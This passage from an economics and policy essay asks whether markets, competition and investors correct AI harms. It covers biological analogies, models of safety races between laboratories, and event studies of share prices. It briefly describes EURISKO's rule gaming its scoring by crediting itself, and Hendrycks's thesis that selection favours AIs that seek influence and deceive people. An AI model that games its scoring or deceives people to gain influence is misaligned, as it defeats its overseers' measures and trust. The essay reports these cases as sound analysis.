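The physics doesn't support the policy. Dispersing energy quickly doesn't make a process desirable, since forest fires do it too. A country that pauses AI research obeys the laws of thermodynamics as strictly as one that subsidises it, so those laws can't help anyone choose between pausing and subsidising.

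Other writers draw nearly the opposite policies from similar comparisons. Helbing (2013), in *Economics 2.0*, admires the immune system and ant colonies because they work without a central commander. But he uses "self-organisation" for any collective pattern, good or bad, and reserves "self-regulation" for rules that lead to a good one. To achieve self-regulation, he proposes new institutions, including a worldwide reputation system. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking likens economists to biologists and policymakers to doctors, whose job is to intervene when a body fails to heal itself.

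### How a body keeps its temperature

A healthy body stays near 37 degrees Celsius through damping feedback, which pushes a quantity back towards a target when it drifts away. This requires a sensor, a target and a means of acting. Nerve cells measure the temperature, a region at the base of the brain compares it with the target, and sweating or shivering reduces the difference. In an invented example where each hour of sweating halves the excess temperature, a body that starts 2 degrees too warm is 1 degree too warm after an hour and 0.25 degrees after three.

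Markets have damping feedback too. In Hayek's example of the tin shortage, the higher price shrinks the shortage that caused it. Falling stocks act as the sensor, and traders respond by changing what they buy and sell. Nobody has to set a target, because the price settles where people want to buy as much tin as others want to sell. Rothschild and Andreessen are right to admire this feedback, but it corrects only gaps between supply and demand for things people trade.

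A bank that will pay more for a reliable chatbot creates demand for reliability, and the market can respond to that demand. The Tennessee teenagers had no such influence. Supply and demand for the sexualised pictures were in balance the whole time, but that market had no sensor for the harm to the girls, and nobody in it had a target for how much harm was acceptable.

People can add the target and sensor that a market lacks. In 1990 the United States Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, required them to measure their emissions, and let them trade permits under the cap. Trading helped firms find the cheapest cuts, but it reduced pollution because Congress had supplied the target, which was the cap, and the sensor, which was the required measurement. Krugman noted that Rothschild presented such permit markets as foreign to orthodox economics, although environmental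 economists had argued for them for decades. A similar scheme for AI would be easier to design for sexualised images, which people can count, than for the chance of a catastrophe.

Andreessen's upward spiral is amplifying feedback, which pushes a quantity further in the direction it is already moving. Rothschild described a good example, the "learning curve". Reason's reviewer reports that a product's price falls by an average of 20 per cent each time its makers' experience of producing it doubles. At that rate, a product that first cost 100 dollars would cost about 51 after three doublings. Lower prices increase sales, which give the makers more experience.

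The spiral helps explain why economies grow, but it gives no reason to expect harm to shrink. An app that undresses people in photographs gets cheaper in the same way as an app that translates menus. Andreessen could reply that growth makes societies rich enough to repair the damage. It often does, but somebody still has to decide to spend the money on repairs.

An ecosystem is even less reliably stable than a body, because it has no target state. Populations of hares and the lynxes that eat them rise and crash in cycles. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen that bacteria released as waste began to build up in the air, and it was probably poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Life recovered as organisms that could tolerate oxygen spread, and most animals now depend on it, but this recovery didn't help the organisms that couldn't tolerate it.

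### Why cells cooperate

Bodies have good damping feedback because natural selection acted on whole bodies. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and those genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. A liver cell that harms the body by multiplying usually dies with it. Some cells still do this and cause cancer, and animals have evolved several defences against it. Helbing makes a similar point about beehives, where the bees are so closely related that evolution should align their interests.

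A firm can prosper for decades while its products harm third parties. Economies also don't reproduce, so selection has not acted on them over many generations. Hayek thought that groups with better rules tended to displace other groups, and a similar process may have shaped old customs such as keeping promises. But it can hardly have shaped customs for handling chatbots, which have existed for only a few years.

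Stewart (2017), in *The Self-Organizing Society*, asks what human societies would need to work as well as bodies do. He accepts that markets organise themselves, but says they also produce financial crises and environmental damage that nobody may have intended. He argues that people's separate interests serve the whole only if people receive enough of the benefits and harms their actions cause, a condition he calls "consequence-capture". This is close to the condition that whoever can fix a failure must be harmed by it.

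Stewart finds that this condition seldom arises unaided. Cooperation on the scale of a body is so useful that evolution should have produced it often, but it rarely has, because free riders take the benefits without contributing. He thinks human societies need constraints that stop free riding, including governments and social norms. Politicians and officials also pursue their own interests, so he wants constraints on them as well. He doesn't consider modern societies "self-correcting" yet, and uses the word for a society that people might one day build.

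In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose objected more generally to three comparisons that economists were then making between firms and organisms. The first gave firms a life cycle of youth and old age. The second, which followed Armen Alchian, treated competition as natural selection, in which profitable firms survive whether or not their managers know what they are doing. In the third, Kenneth Boulding suggested that a firm tries to restore its balance sheet after a shock, much as a body restores its temperature.

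Penrose thought that comparing firms to organisms hid the decisions of the people who run them. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, but firms compete because people want profits, so a theory of competition between firms has to include what people want. Boulding's version, in which firms try to maintain a particular balance sheet, still had to explain which balance sheet managers wanted and why they so often chose to change it. Penrose also pointed out that firms can alter their environment as well as adapt to it. For example, an AI company that dislikes a safety law can lobby to change it.

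### A market where nobody can steal

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, also rejected the comparison with nature, but as admirers of markets. Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to build computer systems in which programs would trade with one another. They concluded that the market was a better model for such systems than nature.

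Their reason was that nature depends much more on predation than markets do. When a lion eats a gazelle, the gazelle loses more than the lion gains, so over generations lions evolve better teeth and gazelles evolve faster legs. Trees also waste resources competing, growing huge trunks to reach the light before their neighbours do, though they could all have as much light if they all stayed close to the ground. Buyers and sellers, by contrast, seek each other out because both expect to gain.

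Miller and Drexler attribute the difference to rules. In their ideal market nobody can take another's goods by force or forge another's trademark, so the only way to get something is to offer something for it. Dishonest sellers do well at first, but buyers learn to buy from others. Checking goods is expensive, so they expect buyers to rely partly on agencies that test products and publish the results.

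They also consider the objection that markets are part of nature because human beings evolved. They answer that people escaped from a world of predators through institutions such as laws, courts, banks and trademarks, and that "biological rules do not deserve the credit". Their paper is a problem for anyone who cites the success of markets as a reason to do without institutions, because in their model the good results follow from rules against force and theft.

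Miller and Drexler took an example of selection going wrong from EURISKO, an early AI program written by Douglas Lenat. Its many rules of thumb competed for computing time. Some rules scored how interesting the others were, and rules with high scores got more time. One rule reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program rated as interesting. Lenat dealt with this by making some of the scoring rules unchangeable, but that also kept them from improving. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that rules could earn but not create, so that rules which only gave one another high scores would run out of it.

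Their remedy was a single general law, with no official deciding which rule of thumb should survive. Defenders of markets can fairly cite it as support for having a few simple institutions. But a law against theft protects people only from what it defines as theft. The teenagers in Tennessee lost no property, so they would have had no grounds for a legal complaint in a market whose laws protected only goods and trademarks.

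### Spontaneous order without the organism

The strongest defence of markets doesn't need the comparison with living things. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's separate actions without anyone designing it, and Hayek said plainly that it was not an organism. In *Rules and Order* (1973), the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he observed that the parts of a grown organism mostly keep fixed places, whereas people in a society move about and change what they do. He also disliked the comparison because writers had almost always used it to defend hierarchy and authority, with some people as the head and others as the hands.

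Hayek also denied that spontaneous orders are always good. If everyone followed a rule of attacking any stranger they met, or of running away, their behavior would be very regular but they would have no society. So he thought it mattered a great deal which rules people follow. He believed most of these rules had developed through custom, but he accepted that an order could still be spontaneous even if people had deliberately made all of its rules. He opposed governments trying to improve such an order by giving separate commands to the people in it.

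On this view, anyone who wants AI failures to correct themselves has to say which rules would make that happen. A law that makes every developer pay for certain harms fits Hayek's idea of a general rule fairly well, unlike a ministry's order to one company about which model to release and when. This distinction between general rules and specific orders is more useful than the one between natural and artificial, and it is compatible with the liability laws that Hanson wants.

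Comparisons with nature can also suggest ideas worth testing. Mike the Mad Biologist (2009), in *Economics, Evolutionary Biology, and the Triumph of Data*, quotes a talk in which Krugman urged economists to learn from evolutionary theorists that "models are metaphors, and that we should use them, not the other way around". Krugman's example is a bird that risks its life to call out a warning. Biologists' explanation is that many of the neighbours it saves are relatives. They don't worry much about why the bird doesn't make a call that only relatives can hear, and assume that it can't.

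*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May, compares banking networks to food webs. Ecologists had studied how the loss of one species can spread through a food web, and Haldane and May asked whether a bank's failure could spread through a network of loans in a similar way. They built a model of banks, with assets and debts in place of predators and prey, and used it to argue for stricter safeguards at the banks whose failure would spread furthest. Researchers who compare AI models to identical crops can likewise check whether the models share flaws, by giving several of them the same hard questions and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

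### Moloch

Some critics of markets use their own image, in which competition destroys whatever people value. Current Affairs' *Darwinism and Markets Don’t Mix* (2021) rejects the picture of firms as wolves fighting for survival, but predicts that "survival of the fittest" among them would lead to "the extinction of all". People discussing AI usually call such a process Moloch, after a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

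Alexander supports the image with an argument, imagining a thousand fish farms on one lake, each earning 1,000 dollars a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, 1 dollar a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If every farm uses one, each earns 700 dollars. But a farmer who then switches his off earns 999, while the others drop to 699. Each farmer gains 299 dollars by switching off, but if they all do it, they earn nothing.

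The conclusion would change if the costs, ownership or rules were different. If a farm's waste cost its owner 400 dollars a month, he would keep his filter running without any agreement. If one company owned all the farms, it would run all the filters. The farmers could also agree to fine anyone who stopped. Alexander himself lists coordination, spare resources and the need to please customers among the things that prevent such disasters. People who say only that "Moloch" will make AI companies cut safety leave all this out. Like Rothschild when he called capitalism inevitable, they mistake something that depends on costs and rules for a force that nobody can affect.

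Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, makes a more careful case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well. He thinks companies and armies under pressure from rivals will hand more decisions to AIs, and that the AIs that spread will tend to be those that gain influence and deceive people when that helps them.

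Lewontin's conditions also apply to dogs, which breeders have made far tamer than wolves by choosing which animals to breed. Developers likewise choose which models to copy, and can reject a deceptive one if they detect the deception. So natural selection alone doesn't determine what AIs will be like. Hendrycks's argument also depends on the claim that competition will leave developers little freedom to choose the safer model. He doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and he proposes limits on what AIs may do and institutions that help rivals cooperate. How much freedom developers have depends on how much safety costs them and how many customers they would lose by paying for it.

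## Does competition raise or lower what developers spend on safety?

Economists have tried to calculate how much freedom competition leaves developers to choose the safer AI model. Three of their results seem to conflict, but all could be right because they concern different harms and different kinds of competition. In one economic model from 2026, competing firms spend more on preventing accidents than a cartel would. In another, competing firms release products before testing them properly, and in a third they divert resources from safety to move faster.

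### The original safety race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build an AI that would transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's level of safety.

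How careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead and on how much the teams mind losing. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity". If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than s − Δ, while staying behind is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

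s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, how safe it can be depends on e. When the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the leader can raise safety only to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5.

Extra teams usually add to the danger because they tend to narrow the leader's advantage. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress. But the teams in their model have no customers, so a careless team never loses sales.

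### Competition between a provider's customers

Customers matter much more in Tsoy's model, where travel agencies rent a chatbot from one provider and bear all the costs of its accidents. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its AI safer. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, and the agencies decide how much further safety training to pay for. Finally, the agencies choose how much to sell.

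Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they have only moved. In Tsoy's formulas, an agency's gain from reducing its own accident costs is

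(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

times the industry's gain, where m is the number of agencies and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With four agencies and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each agency will aim for about 41 per cent more of it than a cartel would.

Not every new competitor improves safety. With the same γ, going from two agencies to four reduces each agency's target for safety data by about 13 per cent, because each one sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. If enough agencies enter the market, the provider takes over the safety work. Its spending rises with the number of agencies, because a single improvement to its model helps all of them and it can charge each a higher fee.

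The competition that Tsoy credits is also between travel agencies, not AI laboratories. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several providers whose customers can't easily switch. In that case, the agencies pay lower fees, but nobody spends more on safety. Agencies that use a free open-weight model generally have less safe chatbots, because no provider is improving the model for them.

Competing firms could spend more on safety than a cartel would and still spend too little. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes what customers gain from the agencies' services but leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers. It also leaves out people who were never customers, such as the Tennessee teenagers. The model covers only faults that become steadily rarer as firms add training data, not catastrophes.

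*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also supports the result within those limits. It argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety work is hard to separate from improving the product.

### Releasing now or testing first

Safety also takes time. A firm that tests a product for six months gives up six months of sales, and a rival may use those months to win its customers. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study this choice between testing longer and releasing sooner, but leave aside how much firms spend on safety research.

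The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI that may be unsafe, and neither knows whether its own is. A firm can release its AI in the first period, and everyone finds out by the end of that period whether it is safe. Or it can spend the first period testing and then decide whether to release. The test never flags a safe AI as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. If a firm releases an unsafe AI, the AI causes harm once and the firm then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe AI early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, for example because it has learned from its users' data or because its customers don't want the trouble of switching.

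Choi and colleagues first ask when a single firm, without a rival, would make the same decision as someone who cared about everybody. The firm ignores what its customers gain beyond the price they pay, which makes it too cautious. It also ignores any harm beyond its own liability, which makes it too eager. The two errors cancel out when

(total harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer benefit ÷ profit.

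Suppose a safe product would bring the firm a profit of 100 and consumers a benefit of 50, and an unsafe one would cost the firm 200 in liability. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the harm to others has to be 100 and the total harm 300. If the firm had to release the product immediately or never, it would accept any risk below one in three, because at one in three the expected profit (2/3 × 100) equals the expected liability (1/3 × 200). Society would accept the same risk, because 2/3 × 150 equals 1/3 × 300.

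If the total harm is 2,000 instead, society should accept a risk of only about 7 per cent, but the firm would still release at 33 per cent. Its liability would have to rise to about 1,333 (2,000 ÷ 1.5) to correct this. Making it pay the full 2,000 would leave it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only two-thirds of the benefit.

A rival can undermine even a well-designed liability rule. Suppose the profit is again 100 and the liability 200, and each AI has a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe. The two AIs are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and a test would reveal which. Releasing without a test gives an expected first-period result of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If both firms test first, each has a 60 per cent chance of earning half the market's profit in the second period, for an expected 30.

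Now suppose a firm that releases alone in the first period would keep 90 per cent of the market. It would lose 20 at first but expect to gain 0.6 × 40, or 24, later, so it would do better by releasing early. If its rival also releases early, the firms share the first-period loss, and the firm loses only 10 to avoid ending up with a tenth of the market. Each firm therefore does better by releasing an untested product whatever the other does. When both do so, each expects to earn 20 instead of the 30 it would expect if both waited.

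The similarity of the two AIs makes this race to the bottom more likely. If their faults were unrelated, the chance of both being safe would be only 36 per cent, and the expected gain from going first would fall to 14.4. That would cover the loss of 10 if the rival released but not the loss of 20 if it waited, so a firm would release only if it expected its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute a firm's decision to release because it expects its rival to release to a "fear of missing out", which substantially widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

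Firms can also wait too long to release. If tests are unreliable and the two AIs are alike, a firm can learn about its own product by letting its rival release first. Each may then wait for the other, even though they would earn more in total if one released early. As the chance of a fault rises, the firms in the model go from racing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither would release early even if they could coordinate. The waiting may cost them money without hurting the public. When a disaster would do great harm and the model's two periods matter equally, society is best off if neither firm releases early.

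Choi and colleagues assume that firms can undo a release, which is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers but not for published weights. They also want governments to support open-weight models, because cheap alternatives weaken the advantage of going first, but their calculations depend on firms being able to withdraw a model, which open release makes impossible.

### A race with one large prize

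*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race that one firm wins, in this case to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

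They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Speed gets any company AGI sooner, but for a company with rivals it also improves the chance of getting there first. Dividing one large laboratory into ten would therefore bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous, even with no increase in total resources.

With enough firms in the market, they keep racing toward AGI even when achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches.

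As an invented example, suppose two firms are racing to build AGI, which is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe but has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that leaves while the other continues still expects to lose 90, whereas if it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 55.

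Leaving would be the better choice if it led the remaining firm to slow down and the risk fell to 15 per cent, because the firm that left would then expect to lose only 45. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a credible promise to develop AI slowly can have a similar effect. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

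The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they use some of the extra resources for safety and the danger can fall, but above a critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A government that limits access to chips might therefore make a small group of developers less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which Andreessen would presumably call a cartel.

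*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. It describes a "suicide region" in which rivals invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Even an existential threat doesn't restrain them there, whereas nuclear deterrence is supposed to work because both sides fear a shared catastrophe. The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because both assume an enormous prize for finishing first and a disaster that nobody can avoid by staying out of the race.

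One of the three economists had earlier found that extra rivals can help. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete by doing something unsafe, and all of them are in danger if the activity passes an unknown threshold. It takes at least two competitors to create the danger, but additional players make everyone less reckless. This is probably because a player with ten rivals has a smaller chance of winning the prize than a player with one, and so has less to gain by keeping up. More competition therefore doesn't always mean more danger, even in models of catastrophe.

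### How much a common rule might change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from competition between laboratories. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for research on more capable AI, while the share for safety research stays at 5 per cent.

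In the main scenario, the racing laboratories use half their computing power for this research and complete the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common limit on research, set to serve the laboratories' joint interests, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

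In the model, the laboratories race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants to win the prize. According to Gan, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the contest accounts for about 44 per cent of the difference.

In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk much less than slowing the race does. If every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, the risk in the main scenario would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of what laboratories normally learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share they devote to it. Five times the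 computing power therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas a slower race gives laboratories years of extra time to learn.

The figures are calculated from a scenario and don't measure real laboratories. Gan assumes that racing firms use half their computing power for research, then calculates how much they must care about winning to use that much. If they have some other reason to do so, the race matters less than Gan calculates. The common rule also excludes losses to anyone outside the laboratories, so a rule meant to protect everyone might be stricter.

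According to Gan, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about new capabilities, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Open release of a finished model's weights, as Meta practises it, also reveals much less than sharing every discovery along the way.

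### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies pay for every accident, so they compete to have fewer. The firms that Choi and colleagues describe pay part of the cost, and a liability rule could make them pay more. Firms racing for AGI would also suffer in a catastrophe, but leaving the race wouldn't protect them from one a rival caused.

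The gain from releasing early matters as much. Suppose a month of testing would save a developer $8 million in expected fines and lost customers. The developer will test the product if releasing it a month earlier is worth $5 million, but will skip the testing if the earlier release is worth $500 million because the first product will dominate the market for years.

A firm can learn from a mistake only if it can undo the release. It can correct a chatbot's refund advice the same afternoon, so competitors can experiment without doing much damage. After a catastrophe, a firm may have no chance to withdraw the product.

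A single company can be careful about some dangers and careless about others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that leading developers work hard on faults that affect their products but neglect research on possible catastrophes. It cites a growing number of reports that firms have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. A company might double its safety budget under competitive pressure and spend all the extra money on faults its customers complain about. Its total safety spending wouldn't show whether anyone was working on dangers its customers can't see.

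Hanson would dispute the assumption of one enormous prize. If AI improves in small steps and several firms stay close together, a company that arrives a month late loses some sales but survives, and developers have more reason to satisfy their customers. But executives who expect the first AGI to determine the world's future will race for it even if Hanson is right.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

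Anthropic's behaviour gives some support to the racing models. Its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. A new version dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

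The exception for a company with a significant lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But Kaplan's explanation makes a stronger claim than the newer models support. In Gan's calculations, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down part of the way, so the risk falls by less than under a common rule. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals also slow down in response to a promise they believe. Both results suggest that a pause by one company could help a little, though Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and may not reinforce restraint.

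The promise has to be credible, but Anthropic wrote its own pledge and could rewrite it. A rival that foresaw this had little reason to slow down. The change also weakens the case for a race to the top, because Anthropic dropped a part of its policy that could have required a large sacrifice, and the parts competitors had copied required little.

The new policy doesn't show that Anthropic cut its safety spending. It introduced public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports, and a company can spend more on safety research while refusing to stop development. AI developers don't publish comparable safety budgets, so outsiders can't directly test models of competition against actual spending.

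Other evidence of competitive pressure is also indirect. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved resources from planned products to speed up the company's response. This shows how quickly a rival can change a laboratory's priorities, but it doesn't show that safety work lost resources. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the quoted passage he didn't say whether the pressures came from competitors, and he also saw them in himself and in society at large.

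### Calls for a common slowdown

If developers are caught in a race they would prefer to slow, they should welcome a rule that binds them all. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

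The companies promised about as much as the models would predict. A laboratory can admit evaluators on its own without falling far behind its competitors. It would lose much more ground by slowing down alone, and Amodei asked for coordination on that. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. That pressure would explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions on developing it.

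Andreessen's suspicion that large companies want a cartel would explain their support too. The contents of a rule are better evidence of their motives than speeches in favour of it. A rule that limits the leaders' largest training runs takes away what they are racing for, but an expensive licence they can easily afford mainly keeps out newcomers. Even a sincere agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly could break competition law unless a government approved it.

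ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, disagreeing with Amodei, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back a model over safety and security concerns. His example counts against any claim that competition leaves a developer no choice, since Meta delayed on its own. OpenAI also paused some of its training after serious incidents that summer. But in Choi and colleagues' model, firms may wait when a fault would be expensive for them, so one delayed product doesn't show that companies would wait when most of the harm would fall on others.

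Donald Trump rejected slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). A common rule also has to cover foreign competitors to work fully, because a Chinese laboratory could continue while American ones waited. Choi and colleagues think that avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

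On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on the pace of development. In Gan's model, the audits could reduce the risk by getting laboratories to put more effort into safety, but each laboratory would still gain as much as before from moving faster.

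## Do customers and investors punish unsafe AI?

A company has more reason to test a product before release if a failure would drive away customers or lower its share price. The threat from customers depends on the reputation condition, which is how the future profits at stake compare with what a firm saves by cutting corners. Economists have studied investors' reactions more often than customers', because daily share prices are public, while companies rarely publish how many customers left after a scandal.

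### How an event study works

If investors expect an AI failure to reduce a company's earnings through fines, lost sales or expensive repairs, its share price should fall as soon as they hear about the failure. But share prices move every day for other reasons, so economists use event studies to estimate how much of a fall the news caused.

They start with an ordinary period before the event and compare the share's daily returns with the market's. This gives two numbers: β, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α, its average daily return apart from those movements. The abnormal return on the day of the event is then

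abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

On 8 February 2023, for example, Reuters reported that an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7 per cent that day, reducing its market value by about 100 billion dollars, while the S&P 500 index fell 1.1 per cent. If Alphabet's β was 1.1 and its α was close to zero, the market's fall accounts for a drop of about 1.2 per cent, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.5 per cent.

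Investors may have taken the wrong answer about astronomy as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. An event study estimates what shareholders expect to lose, so it can show a large loss after a harmless mistake like this one and no loss after a serious injury to someone with no connection to the company.

Averaging over many events should partly cancel out coincidences such as Microsoft's presentation, but it doesn't correct for spillovers between companies. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by Brattle, a consultancy that analyses such cases, warns that news about one AI company can move share prices across the industry or even the whole market. If a chatbot scandal lowers its maker's shares by 6 per cent and the comparison index by 2 per cent, an economist who subtracts the index will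 find a loss of about 4 per cent and miss a third of the damage.

### What failures cost shareholders

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found the largest reported loss, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 per cent, but their sample of five American banks and financial firms was also the smallest. Other financial firms lost 0.13 per cent over three days. The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents.

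An average of five companies can depend almost entirely on one. If four lose 5 per cent each and the fifth loses 85 per cent, the average loss is 21 per cent. Investors might also have been selling shares in a struggling bank anyway, given its weak cash flow. The study shows that a few financial firms lost a lot of value around an AI incident, but not how much a typical firm should expect to lose.

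*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced firms' value, with larger falls at small firms and in more recent years. Small firms probably fell further because the same loss is a bigger share of their value. A failure that costs 50 million dollars takes 5 per cent of the value of a company worth 1 billion, but only 0.0025 per cent of one worth 2 trillion. If so, share prices put the least pressure on the largest companies, whose products reach the most people.

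Song and colleagues also found that inaccurate services damaged firm value most, followed by unsafe services, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. This is roughly the order one would expect if investors were estimating lost sales. A bank that buys an inaccurate system notices and asks for its money back. But someone whose loan application an unfair system rejects is not the system's customer, and may never learn why they were rejected.

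Cyberattacks have a longer record than AI failures and give a reason to be careful with these results. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examines news of attacks on listed companies between 2012 and 2022. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), used share prices for 119 firms over a three-day window around each event. The average abnormal return was −0.89 per cent, which adds up to a loss of 277 billion dollars over the period. By the usual calculation, chance would produce an average this low less than 1 per cent of the time. After two corrections, the result was no longer statistically significant, so ordinary movements in share prices could explain it.

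The first correction allows for the fact that share prices jump around more when there is news, so calm days understate how much a return can vary by chance. The second allows for the companies' resemblance to one another. If many of them are technology firms whose shares rise and fall together, a hundred events contain less information than a hundred independent ones. With n events, a typical variation of σ and an average correlation of ρ between them, the standard error, which measures how far the average could easily be off, is

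(σ ÷ √n) × √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Suppose there are 100 events and the standard deviation σ is 3 per cent. If the events are independent, the standard error is 0.3 per cent. Economists would then accept a loss of 0.89 per cent as a real effect, because it is about three times the standard error. If the correlation ρ between events is only 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.73 per cent, and economists would not accept the same loss because it is 1.2 times the standard error. AI incidents cluster in a handful of technology companies, so correcting for correlation matters at least as much for them.

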